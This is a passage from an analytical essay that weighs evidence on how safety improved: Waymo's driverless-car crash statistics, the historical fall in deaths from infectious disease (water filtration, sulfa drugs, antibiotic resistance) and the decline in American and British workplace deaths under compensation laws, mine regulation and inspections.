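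Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The 92 percent reduction in injuries that Crawford cites is a reduction in insurance claims for bodily injury, from a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, instead used crash reports covering 56.7 million miles driven through January 2025. They compared Waymo with human driving on surface streets in the same cities, adjusting the human benchmark for the areas where Waymo operates and for minor injury crashes that people don't report to the police. They counted Waymo's crashes regardless of who was at fault.

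Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85 percent less common, but there were so few that the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 99 percent. All the researchers worked for Waymo, but outsiders can check much of the crash data because NHTSA requires companies to report it and publishes the reports.

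The benchmark averages everyone driving on those streets, including drunk drivers and people in twenty-year-old cars. Software that beats it is safer for a passenger than a typical mix of human drivers, but it may not be safer than a sober, rested person in a new car with automatic braking. That harder comparison matters if society could get more people to drive that way.

The study covers far too few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate for 2024, human drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths in the study's 56.7 million miles, so they would have about an even chance of driving that far without one. By September 2025 Waymo reported 127 million miles, which raises the expected number only to about 1.5. That figure is probably too high for a fair comparison, since the national rate includes fast rural roads where the taxis rarely went. Showing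 that the cars kill fewer people would take at least several hundred million miles, and more if any deaths occurred.

Injury rates offer some indirect evidence about deaths, because a car that avoids most serious crashes will probably avoid most deadly ones. But deadly crashes may have different causes from those that injure people. A rare software fault at high speed could kill several people without having caused any minor injuries beforehand. There are also so few deaths that the result depends heavily on how researchers treat each one. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Under the rule that Kusano and colleagues used, this counts as a fatal crash involving a Waymo.

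## Deaths from disease: medicine, sanitation and wealth

Traffic deaths in the United States peaked at about 30 per 100,000 people a year. Infectious diseases killed nearly 800 per 100,000 in 1900, so their decline lengthened lives far more than safer travel did.

Before 1800, children accounted for a large share of all deaths. *Infant and Child Death in the Human Environment of Evolutionary Adaptation* (Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson, 2013) compiles figures from dozens of historical societies. About a quarter of newborns died within a year, and almost half died before adulthood. The historian James Riley estimated in 2005 that world life expectancy was about 29 years in 1800 and only 32 in 1900. The United Nations put it at 73 in 2024, and estimates that fewer than 4 percent of children now die before age five.

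Life expectancy at birth is an average, so early deaths lower it sharply. If half of a population died at age 2 and the other half at 56, life expectancy would be 29, although nobody would die at that age.

In the United States, life expectancy rose from 47 years in 1900 to 79 in 2024. Deaths from infectious disease fell from 797 per 100,000 people in 1900 to 36 in 1980 (Armstrong, Conn and Pinner, 1999, *Journal of the American Medical Association*). AIDS and later Covid-19 pushed the rate up again, but it stayed far below its 1900 level.

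### McKeown's argument from timing

Much of this decline came before doctors could cure these diseases. Sulfa drugs, the first effective treatment for several common infections, reached American patients in about 1937. By then the death rate from infectious disease was down to 283 per 100,000, after about two-thirds of its total decline to 1980. Eric Gilliam, writing for the Good Science Project, concludes that clean water, window screens and other public health measures had nearly solved the problem before modern medicines arrived.

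Infections still caused about a quarter of American deaths in 1937, and over the next fifteen years the death rate from them fell by another 73 percent. Most of the reduction in deaths per 100,000 happened before antibacterial drugs came into use, but the death rate fell faster afterward in percentage terms, by about 8 percent a year compared with 3 percent before.

Thomas McKeown, a British physician, built a general theory on this kind of timing in *The Modern Rise of Population* (1976), using the causes of death that officials in England and Wales had recorded since the early Victorian period. Tuberculosis was his best example. He estimated that streptomycin, the first drug to cure it, halved the number of tuberculosis deaths between 1948 and 1971. But deaths had already been falling for a century, so the drug prevented only about 3 percent of the tuberculosis deaths that would otherwise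 have occurred between 1848 and 1971.

McKeown then argued by elimination. Medicine had come too late to explain the decline, except for a few measures such as smallpox vaccination. Sanitation could prevent diseases that spread through water and food, but diseases that spread through the air accounted for more of the decline. He doubted that so many microbes had become milder at the same time. That left better nutrition, which would help people survive infections of every kind and which he attributed to rising living standards.

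This method works only if McKeown was right to reject each of the other causes, and he had little direct evidence about what people ate. The historian Simon Szreter objected in 1988 that deaths recorded as bronchitis, pneumonia and influenza rose in the later nineteenth century, although better-fed people should have resisted those diseases too. Szreter gave more of the credit to local governments that paid for water, sewers and housing inspection. In *Rethinking McKeown* (2002), he argued that McKeown had overlooked the political movement committed to redistribution that made economic growth good for people's health.

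In *The McKeown thesis*, Colgrove (2002) described McKeown's conclusions as largely discredited. But McKeown's point about timing still held, because tuberculosis deaths fell in Victorian England before effective drugs existed.

### Longer lives at the same income

In *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975), the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person in the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s to test how much income mattered. In each period, life expectancy rose steeply with income among poor countries and leveled off among rich ones, a pattern now called the Preston curve.

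The whole curve also moved upward over time, so life expectancy at a given real income was higher in the 1960s than in the 1930s. Suppose a country's income doubles while its life expectancy rises from 40 to 58. If life expectancy at the higher income was already 45 on the old curve, income growth accounts for 5 of the 18 added years and the shift in the curve for the other 13. By this kind of calculation, Preston attributed only 10 to 25 percent of the world's gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s to rising incomes.

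The remaining 75 to 90 percent includes everything that let people live longer without being richer, such as vaccines, insecticides, foreign aid and handwashing. This share is only an indirect measure of the importance of knowledge, but evidence about doctors' families also suggests that knowledge mattered a great deal. Preston and Michael Haines found in *Fatal Years* (1991) that the children of American doctors around 1900 died at a rate only about 6 percent below the national average. Doctors had more money than most parents and all the medical training of the time, but neither helped much. By the mid-1920s, when doctors knew much more about how infections spread, their children's death rate was about a third below average.

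### Did clean water cause the decline?

For many years, the best evidence that public works reduced deaths from disease came from *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005), by the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller. American cities began to filter and chlorinate their water at different times, so Cutler and Miller could compare them. If filtration saved lives, deaths in a city should have dropped relative to deaths elsewhere after its plant opened.

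Cutler and Miller collected death rates for 13 large cities from 1900 to 1936. Their model allowed each city its own starting level and trend, removed changes common to all the cities in a given year, and adjusted for the residents' age, sex, race and birthplace. They estimated that water filtration reduced total deaths by about 15 percent and infant deaths by about 35 percent (16 and 43 log points, or hundredths of a natural logarithm).

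Filtration and chlorination together reduced total deaths by 13 log points, or 12 percent. Total mortality in the cities had fallen by 30 percent, so clean water seemed to account for about 41 percent of the decline. The economists originally reported shares of 43 percent for total deaths and 74 percent for infant deaths because they had compared log points with percentages. They corrected the shares to 41 and 59 percent in an *Erratum*.

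Their breakdown by disease was a reason for caution, because waterborne diseases accounted for only about 5 of the 41 percentage points, while pneumonia, tuberculosis, meningitis and diphtheria accounted for about 20. Clean water might have prevented those deaths indirectly, if typhoid and diarrhea had left people too weak to survive other infections. But this indirect effect would have to be four times as large as the direct one, a claim that needs strong evidence.

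In *Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2019), Anderson, Charles and Rees extended the data to 25 cities and to 1940. They also examined aqueducts and similar projects, sewage treatment, limits on bacteria in milk, and tuberculosis tests for dairy cows. Filtration reduced typhoid deaths by 36 percent and infant deaths by 11 to 12 percent, but it reduced total deaths by no more than 2 percent, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. They found little evidence that any of the other measures worked.

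Infant deaths in these cities fell from 383 per 100,000 residents in 1900 to 80 in 1940. Anderson and his colleagues estimated that without filtration plants, the figure for 1940 would have been 97. Filtration therefore accounted for 17 of the 303 deaths avoided per 100,000 residents, or less than 6 percent.

To find out why their results were so different, Anderson and colleagues repeated the original analysis on the original 13 cities, making one change at a time. The table gives the estimated effect of filtration after each change, in log points.

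| Change | Total deaths | Infant deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | −16 | −43 |
| Remove false zeros for Memphis | −13 | −37 |
| Use consistent population figures | −8 | – |
| Correct the infant death counts | – | −13 |
| Revise the dates of filtration and chlorination | −4.3 | −3.8 |
| Use Anderson and colleagues' own model | −4.2 | −9.6 |

Some of the changes corrected plain mistakes. Memphis did not report its deaths to the Census Bureau in 1916, and Cutler and Miller accidentally entered the missing figure as zero when they adjusted later years for past mortality. They also got 79 of 410 infant death counts wrong. For Pittsburgh in 1901, they seem to have copied the 6,578 deaths at all ages instead of the 1,580 infant deaths.

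The population figures are more open to argument. For the years through 1917, Cutler and Miller used death rates that the Census Bureau published at the time. The bureau assumed that cities kept growing after 1910 as they had between 1900 and 1910, but Detroit grew much faster. The bureau's method gave Detroit just over 600,000 people in 1917, while a straight line between the 1910 and 1920 censuses gives more than 800,000. Dividing the same deaths by the larger population lowers the city's death rate from 1,894 to 1,405 per 100,000. Cutler and Miller switched to the straight-line method after 1917, so Detroit's recorded death rate would have dropped by about a quarter even if its health had not changed.

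In their *Comment on "Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts"* (2020), Cutler and Miller accepted the corrections to the Memphis and infant figures and agreed that the estimated effect on infant deaths fell from 43 log points to 13. They kept an estimate of 13 log points for total deaths and still credited clean water with 38 percent of the overall decline. They called the choice of population figures debatable and defended their dates for water treatment, which they had checked by telephoning the waterworks. Philadelphia, for example, opened its filtration plants in stages from 1902 to 1909. Anderson and his colleagues had dated filtration there to 1906, before the city finished the plant that supplied most of its water.

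Cutler and Miller also showed that the estimated effect of filtration depends heavily on how a plant's first year is counted. With the other side's dates, the estimated reduction in total deaths was 9 log points if a plant that opened in October counted as a quarter of a year of filtration, and 15 if it counted as a full year. They took this as a reason to trust their original result, but it could equally be a reason to distrust any precise estimate from 13 cities.

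Anderson, Charles and Rees had already drawn that conclusion in *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2019), a reply to an earlier version of the comment. In their preferred estimates, filtration accounts for 8 to 14 percent of the decline in total deaths. They also pointed out that in 2018 Cutler himself, with Maryaline Catillon and Thomas Getzen, had found a reduction of only 4 percent using data from the same 13 cities.

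The consistent population figures seem more credible, since they use the 1920 census rather than a forecast made before it. If using them is the only change to Cutler and Miller's corrected analysis, filtration accounts for about a quarter of the decline. Filtration's contribution could therefore have been anywhere from small to substantial, but clean water was probably not the main cause of the fall in urban deaths after 1900.

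Clean water may have mattered more in combination with sewers, because it does less good where people are still exposed to sewage. Every major American city had begun to install sewers by early in the period. Marcella Alsan and Claudia Goldin (2019) studied 60 Massachusetts municipalities between 1880 and 1920, some of which got clean water and sewers at different times. They attributed about a third of the fall in deaths of children under five, and nearly half of the fall in infant deaths, to having both.

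Anderson and his colleagues suggest better living conditions, nutrition, refrigeration and medical techniques as other possible causes of the decline in urban mortality, but call these educated guesses. Their results therefore give reason to reconsider an explanation like McKeown's, but don't provide evidence for it.

### The first effective drugs

The effect of sulfa drugs is easier to measure than that of clean water, because the drugs spread across the United States within a few years and doctors knew which diseases they treated. The mixture that poisoned more than 100 Americans in 1937 contained one of these antibiotics, but in safer forms they could cure several deadly infections.

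*Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality* (Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith, 2010) compared deaths from diseases the drugs could treat with deaths from diseases they could not, such as tuberculosis. Better food or housing should have reduced deaths in both groups, so a sudden drop in deaths from only the treatable diseases would suggest that the drugs were responsible.

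They found that between 1937 and 1943, before most civilians could get penicillin, sulfa drugs reduced maternal deaths by 24 to 36 percent, pneumonia deaths by 17 to 32 percent and scarlet fever deaths by 52 to 65 percent. The drugs reduced deaths from all causes by 2 to 3 percent and added 0.4 to 0.7 years to life expectancy. That is a small part of the 32 years Americans have gained since 1900, but a large effect for a single class of drugs in six years.

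White Americans benefited more from the drugs than Black Americans did. Among Black Americans who were young when the drugs arrived, later gains in education and income were larger in states with less discrimination, according to *The long run economic effects of medical innovation and the role of opportunities* (2026).

Vaccines have probably saved many more lives than sulfa drugs. The last naturally occurring case of smallpox was in 1977, after a worldwide vaccination campaign (Columbia Mailman School of Public Health). Andrew Shattock and colleagues (2024), in *The Lancet*, estimated that vaccination against 14 diseases had saved 154 million lives since 1974 and accounted for 40 percent of the fall in global infant mortality. Their figures come from models of what would have happened without vaccines, so they are less certain than the sulfa results. McKeown's argument that medicine came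 too late does not apply to poor countries after 1950, where vaccines and antibiotics often arrived before sewers.

### Richer towns, shorter lives

Economic growth by itself did not make people safer in the British industrial towns of the early nineteenth century, which were at the center of the fastest industrial growth in the world. Szreter and Graham Mooney (1998), in *The Economic History Review*, estimated that life expectancy in the large provincial cities of England and Wales fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s. It did not clearly exceed its earlier level until the 1870s. Life expectancy in the country as a whole was about 41.

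Factories drew people into crowded districts where sewage got into the wells and infections passed quickly from house to house. Historians call the higher death rate in towns than in the countryside the *urban mortality penalty*. Because of this penalty, a country's death rate can rise as more people move to towns, even if no town becomes more dangerous.

Romola Davenport (2020), also in *The Economic History Review*, found that deaths of young children rose at about this time in many kinds of places, including some rural ones, and that the rise coincided with a more virulent form of scarlet fever. Her evidence weakens the claim that industrial growth caused the increase, but whichever explanation is right, growth did not prevent it.

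British towns could have built more sewers and waterworks decades before most of them did. In Szreter's account, the small property owners who dominated local elections resisted the cost, and spending increased after Parliament extended the vote to many working men in the late 1860s. Economic growth helped pay for the work but did not determine when it began. In the United States, large cities were still much deadlier than the countryside in 1900, and their death rates became comparable to rural ones only by 1940.

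### A hazard created by a cure

Antibiotic resistance can develop when a few bacteria in an infection carry a mutation that protects them from the drug. The drug kills their competitors, and the survivors multiply and spread to other people. Many bacteria can also pass resistance genes directly to bacteria of other species. By the mid-1940s, many strains of gonorrhea no longer responded to sulfa drugs, which had come into use less than ten years earlier.

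Wide use of an antibiotic gradually makes it less effective, so chemists have to keep finding new drugs just to preserve the safety that people already have. Road safety doesn't have this problem with better brakes, which keep working however many drivers use them.

The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance Project (2024), in *The Lancet*, estimated that resistant bacterial infections played a part in 4.71 million deaths in 2021. It attributed 1.14 million of these to resistance itself, meaning the patients would have survived if the bacteria had been treatable. It forecast 1.91 million such deaths a year by 2050. The World Health Organization's *Global Antibiotic Resistance Surveillance Report* (2025) estimated that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant. The true share could be lower, because many poor countries test mainly their sickest patients,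 who are more likely to have resistant infections.

Antibiotic resistance caused more than a million deaths in every year from 1990 to 2021. But the world's population grew by about half over that time, so the death rate fell. Among children under five, these deaths fell by more than half, largely because fewer children caught serious infections, while among people over 70 they rose by more than 80 percent. Vaccines and clean water help by preventing infections that would otherwise need antibiotics.

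Resistance therefore fits Crawford's view that solutions create new problems, and so far the new problem is much smaller than the old one. In 2021 resistance killed about 14 people per 100,000 worldwide, whereas infections killed 797 per 100,000 in the United States in 1900. It is less certain that people will keep solving it. Doctors try to save a new antibiotic for patients whom nothing else can cure, which is good for public health but leaves its maker with few sales. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and went bankrupt the next year. To make up for low sales, Britain now pays companies a fixed annual fee for some antibiotics, regardless of how much its hospitals use.

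### How much was technology?

Technology is hard to separate from knowledge, income and public works, as the history of water filters shows. The simplest filter was a bed of sand over gravel and drainpipes, which engineers first used to make water clearer. American cities built filtration plants in large numbers only as bacteriologists learned how water spread disease and voters demanded protection. Cities also needed taxes to pay for the plants.

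Sanitation could reduce disease even when the theory behind it was wrong. London built a new sewer system after the stench of the Thames became unbearable in 1858, when most officials believed that bad smells caused disease. But the sewers carried away the bacteria that cause cholera.

Technology in the narrow sense of drugs, vaccines and machines explains only part of the fall in American deaths from infection before 1937, but much more of the fall after that and much of the later gain in life expectancy in poor countries. The case for technology is considerably stronger if it also includes scientific knowledge and the public works that used it, though the causes of the decline between 1900 and 1937 remain partly unknown. Rising income alone is the weakest explanation, since Preston found that it accounted for at most a quarter of the world's gain in life expectancy in the middle of the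 twentieth century. Crawford's second premise therefore holds for disease if progress means learning how to prevent illness and then paying to do it, but not if it means economic growth alone, because child mortality in Britain's industrial cities stayed high for decades while the country grew richer.

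## Deaths at work: machines, changing jobs or safety law

American workers today are about 90 percent less likely to die of an injury on the job than they were a century ago. Some of this gain comes from *structural change*, the movement of workers between industries. If enough people leave mines and farms for shops and offices, work becomes safer on average even if no job does. The rest of the gain comes from safer machines and practices, which employers adopted partly because new laws made accidents expensive.

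### The American and British records

Nobody reliably counted American work deaths in the early twentieth century. For the years around 1912, the National Safety Council estimated 18,000 to 21,000 deaths a year, while the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Occupational Safety and Health* estimates 35,000. Since then, different organizations have counted deaths under different rules. In the table below, the rates for 1913 and 1933 and the death-certificate rate for 1980 come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Improvements in Workplace Safety* (1999). The recent rates come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026).

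| Year | Deaths per 100,000 workers | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 61 | Bureau of Labor Statistics (early estimate) |
| 1933 | 37 | National Safety Council |
| 1980 | 13 | National Safety Council |
| 1980 | 7.5 | Federal researchers, from death certificates |
| 2015 | 3.4 | Bureau of Labor Statistics (census) |
| 2024 | 3.3 | Bureau of Labor Statistics (census) |

The two rates for 1980 differ so much because the council estimated its totals, while the researchers counted only deaths recorded as work-related on death certificates, and so missed some. In the 1990s the council adopted the bureau's census, which begins in 1992, and had to reclassify several thousand deaths a year as deaths at home or in public. Part of the fall in the council's series therefore comes from a change in counting. But even if the true rate in 1913 was half the estimate, it fell almost 90 percent by 2024.

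Most of that improvement came before 2015, when the rate was 3.4. It rose to 3.7 in 2022 and was 3.3 in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) also includes deaths that have little to do with machinery. Of the 5,070 deaths that year, 733 were homicides or suicides and 410 were drug or alcohol overdoses. Without those 1,143 deaths, the rate would have been about 2.6.

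Britain's rate is much lower. The national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, counted 126 deaths in the year to March 2026, or 0.37 per 100,000 workers, compared with 495 deaths in 1981 (*Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026*). The British count excludes deaths on public roads, in the air and at sea, while transport accounts for 38 percent of the American total. But even without any transport deaths, violence or overdoses, the American rate is about 1.3 per 100,000, more than three times the British rate.

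### When machines made work more dangerous

The economic historian Mark Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, describes American industry in the late nineteenth century as both very productive and very dangerous. Deaths among American bituminous (soft coal) miners rose from 252 per 100,000 a year in the early 1890s to 353 in the early 1900s, while the rate in British coal mines fell from 161 to 128.

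The American method of mining coal produced more coal per worker than the British method, but it also killed more workers. American coal lay near the surface and was cheap, so companies left some of it standing as pillars to hold up the roof, a method called room and pillar. Miners worked in separate rooms, where a supervisor seldom saw them. They blasted a lot, and because most were paid by the ton, they had a reason to hurry. British coal was deep and expensive, so companies took out nearly all of it and held up the roof with waste rock. They kept their miners close together, which made supervision easier.

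American employers also had little financial reason to prevent accidents. An injured worker could sue, but courts usually sided with the employer if the worker had accepted the risk, if a fellow employee had caused the accident or if the worker was partly to blame. Surveys from around 1900 found that only about half of the families of workers who died received anything, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. Aldrich's *Safety First* attributes the growing danger to this legal system together with new technology and careless working practices.

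The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The job safety law of 1970* (1981) describes the factories built after the Civil War as a jumble of belts, pulleys and gears, where inexperienced and often very young people worked. But records from before the 1880s are too fragmentary to show whether these factories were more dangerous than the ladders, animals and hand tools that people had worked with earlier.

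New technology at first made railroad work more dangerous, then removed some of the danger. Trainmen had to step between moving freight cars to couple them, and climb onto the roofs to turn the brakes by hand when the train had to stop. In the late 1880s, George Westinghouse adapted his air brake to long freight trains and Ely Janney developed an automatic coupler. Railroads began to install both because they improved productivity as well as safety. Congress made them compulsory in 1893, and they were in wide use by 1900.

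According to Aldrich's figures, these devices cut deaths among American trainmen coupling cars from about 173 per 100,000 a year in 1889 to 78 in 1901. Deaths from falling off cars or hitting overhead obstructions fell from about 325 to 203. But the death rate from all causes fell only from 852 to 735, because deaths from other causes rose by more than a quarter. American railroads had cheap track and few signals, so derailments and collisions were common, and better couplers did not prevent them. In Britain, the overall death rate for similar workers was 221.

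The coupler also shows how a law can help a safer machine spread. Railroads were already buying couplers, so the 1893 law probably mattered most for the companies that would otherwise have waited. After 1900, railroad unions won many more rules about locomotives and freight cars, but Aldrich judges that even together these had little effect, because they dealt with minor hazards.

Machines later removed many of the dangers that earlier machines had created. Factories that switched from steam to electricity could remove many of the belts and shafts that carried power across the room. *Temporal trends in occupational injuries treated in US emergency departments, 2012–2019* reports that, in recent decades, logging companies that replaced chainsaws with harvesting machines have had far fewer injuries. It also cites a study that found 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers for each standard deviation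 increase in automation.

### Safer jobs or different jobs?

To separate structural change from improvements within jobs, researchers calculate what the death rate would have been if only one of them had happened. Suppose that 30 percent of workers have dangerous jobs, with 100 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, and 70 percent have safer jobs, with 10. The average is 37. A generation later, 10 percent have dangerous jobs, with 40 deaths per 100,000, and 90 percent have safer jobs, with 5. The average is now 8.5. The table shows these two averages and the two hypothetical ones.

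| | Old death rates | New death rates |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix of jobs | 37 | 15.5 |
| New mix of jobs | 19 | 8.5 |

The average fell by 28.5. If the mix of jobs changes first, the average drops from 37 to 19, so the change in mix accounts for 18 of the 28.5, or 63 percent. If the jobs become safer first, the average drops to 15.5, and the change in mix then accounts for only 7, or 25 percent. The shares differ because moving workers out of a dangerous job saves more lives before that job has become safer. As with seat belts and seat belt laws, the figures cannot show which order is right.

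Loomis, Richardson and colleagues (2004), in *Deindustrialisation and the long term decline in fatal occupational injuries*, estimated how much the movement of workers between industries contributed to the fall in the death rate in US private industry. They used death certificates for 67,888 workers who died in accidents between 1980 and 1996, and sorted the deaths into 45 industries. The death rate fell from 5.48 to 2.99 per 100,000 over that period. If each industry had kept its 1980 share of workers, the rate in 1996 would have been 3.41.

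Structural change accounts for 17 percent of the decline in the figures from Loomis and colleagues, or 0.42 of 2.49. They report 10 to 15 percent, but that range describes how much structural change lowered the final rate, since 2.99 is 12 percent less than 3.41. Their method also counts structural change second, which gave the smaller answer in the example above. Counting it first would probably give a larger share, perhaps a quarter, because the gap in death rates between shrinking industries and the rest was wider in 1980 than in 1996. Either way, most of the improvement happened within industries.

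British researchers got a very different result for nonfatal injuries. *Trends and context to rates of workplace injury* (Davies and Jones 2005) covers the years from 1986 to 2003, when the rate of reported injuries fell by about a third. Changes in people's occupations would have reduced the rate by about 20 percent even if no occupation had become safer. In *Reflections on Robens* (Spence 2022), a former chief statistician at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) attributes about 60 percent of the fall to these changes.

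The two estimates differ partly because the British one sorts people by occupation and the American one by industry. When a steel company replaces furnace workers with programmers, the American method counts the result as safer steelmaking, while the British method counts it as a change of jobs. The causes of minor injuries also differ from those of deaths, so neither percentage should be applied to the other country.

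The movement of workers between industries cannot explain why a single industry became safer. In American steelmaking, deaths per million hours worked fell by two-thirds between 1910–13 and 1937–39, and injuries fell by almost three-quarters. Moving into services also does not always make people safer. *Emerging Labor Market Trends and Workplace Safety and Health* (Nestoriak and Ruser, 2007) reports 5.9 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in American health care in 2005, compared with 6.3 in manufacturing and an average of 4.6.

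Technology can also change which jobs people do. Tractors let fewer people grow the same amount of food, and many of those who left farming found less dangerous work. The lives saved this way support Crawford's premise that progress made people safer, even though farming itself didn't have to become safer. Other jobs disappeared because companies moved the work to another country, where workers may now face the same danger.

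### Workers' compensation

Between 1911 and 1921, 44 American states passed workers' compensation laws. Injured workers no longer had to sue and prove that the employer was negligent. The employer, usually through an insurer, paid a fixed amount for any injury at work, whoever was at fault.

Compensation laws gave employers a reason to prevent accidents. Aldrich estimates that a death on the railroads cost the company roughly $200 before Congress made railroads more liable for accidents in 1908, and roughly $2,000 afterward. A $500 machine guard that would probably prevent one death while in use would lose a company money at the earlier amount but save it money at the later one. Aldrich dates the long decline in American work accidents from these changes in the law. Large companies set up safety departments, guarded their machines and in 1913 founded the National Safety Council to share what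 they learned.

The incentive is much weaker if a company's own accidents don't affect what it pays. Insurers charged small companies about the same premium whether they had many accidents or few, and Aldrich finds that the laws did little to improve safety at these companies.

The laws may even have made coal mining more dangerous. In *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987), the economist Price Fishback compared states before and after they changed their laws and found that death rates in coal mines rose after states adopted workers' compensation. Supervising men who worked alone in scattered rooms was expensive, so a mining company might find it less expensive to pay for accidents than to prevent them. Miners could earn more by cutting coal instead of stopping to prop up the roof, and this risk became a little less costly because they knew that they or their families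 would now receive something after an accident.

Factory owners had more control over the hazards in their buildings. In *Liability for Industrial Accidents* (1976), James Chelius found that deaths from machinery fell in states that replaced the old negligence rules with workers' compensation. His result and Fishback's are compatible if workers' compensation works best where the person who pays for an accident can also prevent it.

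More recent evidence mostly favors workers' compensation. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989) that American death rates at work would be more than 20 percent higher without the system. They compared industries and states with different benefit levels, so their estimate depends on whether they adjusted properly for other differences among those industries and states.

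### Coal mines before and after 1969

In November 1968 an explosion at a coal mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men. The next year Congress passed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act, which required at least four full inspections of every underground mine each year, introduced fines for all violations and limited the amount of coal dust in the air. The figures below come from the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal mine regulator.

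| Year | Coal miners | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 miners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 483,239 | 643 | 133 |
| 1960 | 189,679 | 325 | 171 |
| 1970 | 144,480 | 260 | 180 |
| 1980 | 253,007 | 133 | 53 |
| 1990 | 168,625 | 66 | 39 |

Between 1950 and 1970, machines replaced most of the miners who had loaded coal by hand. Deaths fell by 60 percent, but only because there were far fewer miners. The annual death rate per miner rose, partly because many mines had operated part-time in 1950 and miners later worked longer years. Injuries per hour worked fell by a fifth over the same period.

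In the ten years after the act took effect, the death rate fell by 71 percent. The regulator began to count office workers as miners in 1973, which lowers the later rates slightly. The share of coal from strip mines, which are safer than underground ones, also rose from 44 to about 59 percent. But even if nobody had died in strip mines, and workers had moved there in proportion to the coal, that shift would have reduced the death rate by only about a quarter. The rate fell even though mines were hiring many inexperienced workers, who are more likely to have accidents.

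In *Can Government Regulate Safety?* (1980), Michael Lewis-Beck and John Alford tested whether the trend in coal-mining deaths changed after the federal mining laws of 1941, 1952 and 1969. They found that deaths fell after the 1941 and 1969 laws, but found no such effect for the weaker 1952 law. This makes it less likely that the drop in the 1970s was a coincidence, though a study of three laws in one industry cannot rule that out.

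Technology also helped make work safer, sometimes without any compulsion. The Bureau of Mines, which Congress founded in 1910 to do research, worked out how to prevent many explosions, for example by covering flammable coal dust with powdered rock. Explosions became less common, but in 1940 six of them killed 276 men. Congress then introduced federal inspections in 1941, years after mining companies had learned how to prevent many such explosions.

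Safer mining in the 1970s probably reduced output. Daily coal output per underground miner fell by nearly half in the decade after the act. Strikes and new recruits explain part of the fall, and the safety rules explain part of the rest. This looks more like Crawford's trade-off between safety and speed than an invention that improved both.

### Do safety inspections work?

In the 1960s injuries in American manufacturing rose by about a quarter as factories worked at full capacity and hired new workers. In 1970 Congress passed a safety law for most workplaces and created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to enforce it.

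The first statistical studies found that OSHA had little effect on injuries. In *The Impact of Occupational Safety and Health Regulation* (1979), Viscusi used data from 1972 to 1975 to compare industries that OSHA inspected and fined more heavily with others, and found no significant reduction in injuries. He argued that this was unsurprising because most companies could expect to go many years without an inspection and the fines were small. Workers' compensation premiums and the extra pay that dangerous jobs required gave employers much stronger financial reasons to avoid accidents. Using data through 1983, he later found a small reduction in injuries.

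These studies had trouble separating the effect of inspections from the reasons for them. Inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had accidents, so an inspected company may look dangerous even if the inspection helped. It may also have improved without the inspection, because its bad year was partly bad luck.

California offered a way around this problem because its state agency randomly chose some workplaces in high-injury industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 uninspected ones, matched by industry and region, and followed injury claims at both groups from 1996 to 2006. They subtracted the change at the uninspected workplaces from the change at the inspected ones, which removes any trend that both groups shared.

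After an inspection, workplaces had about 9 percent fewer injuries, and the cost of their compensation claims fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or drove companies out of business. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year.

The agency chose workplaces at random, but the comparison was not quite a randomized experiment, because the researchers did not have the list the agency had drawn from and had to choose the comparison group themselves. Some companies in that group may have been on the list but gone uninspected because an inspector decided not to visit. For this reason, the Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* rates the evidence as moderate. The study also covers only single-site companies with at least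 ten employees, and it measures injuries because so few workplaces would have had too few deaths to compare.

The same three researchers later studied a federal program that assigned inspections at random. The program targeted the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 percent. This strongly supports the California result.

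Viscusi's findings and these later ones can both be right, because federal and state inspectors visit only roughly one in a hundred American workplaces a year. Even if every visit reduced injuries by 9 percent for five years, the national rate would fall by less than half a percent. Inspections would matter more if the possibility of one made other companies careful, but comparing inspected and uninspected companies cannot measure this effect, since both groups know an inspector might come.

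Britain's experience also leaves some doubt about how much a particular law achieves. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 replaced many detailed rules with a general duty on employers to protect their workers. Spence calculates that the rate of fatal injuries fell by 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1970 and by 4.8 percent a year from 1974 to 2020. But over similar periods it fell by 4.4 percent a year in France, 4.5 in Spain and 4.6 in Canada, which had different systems. All these countries regulated safety in some way, so the comparison is better evidence about the British approach than about whether law matters at all.

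### Higher wages and stronger unions

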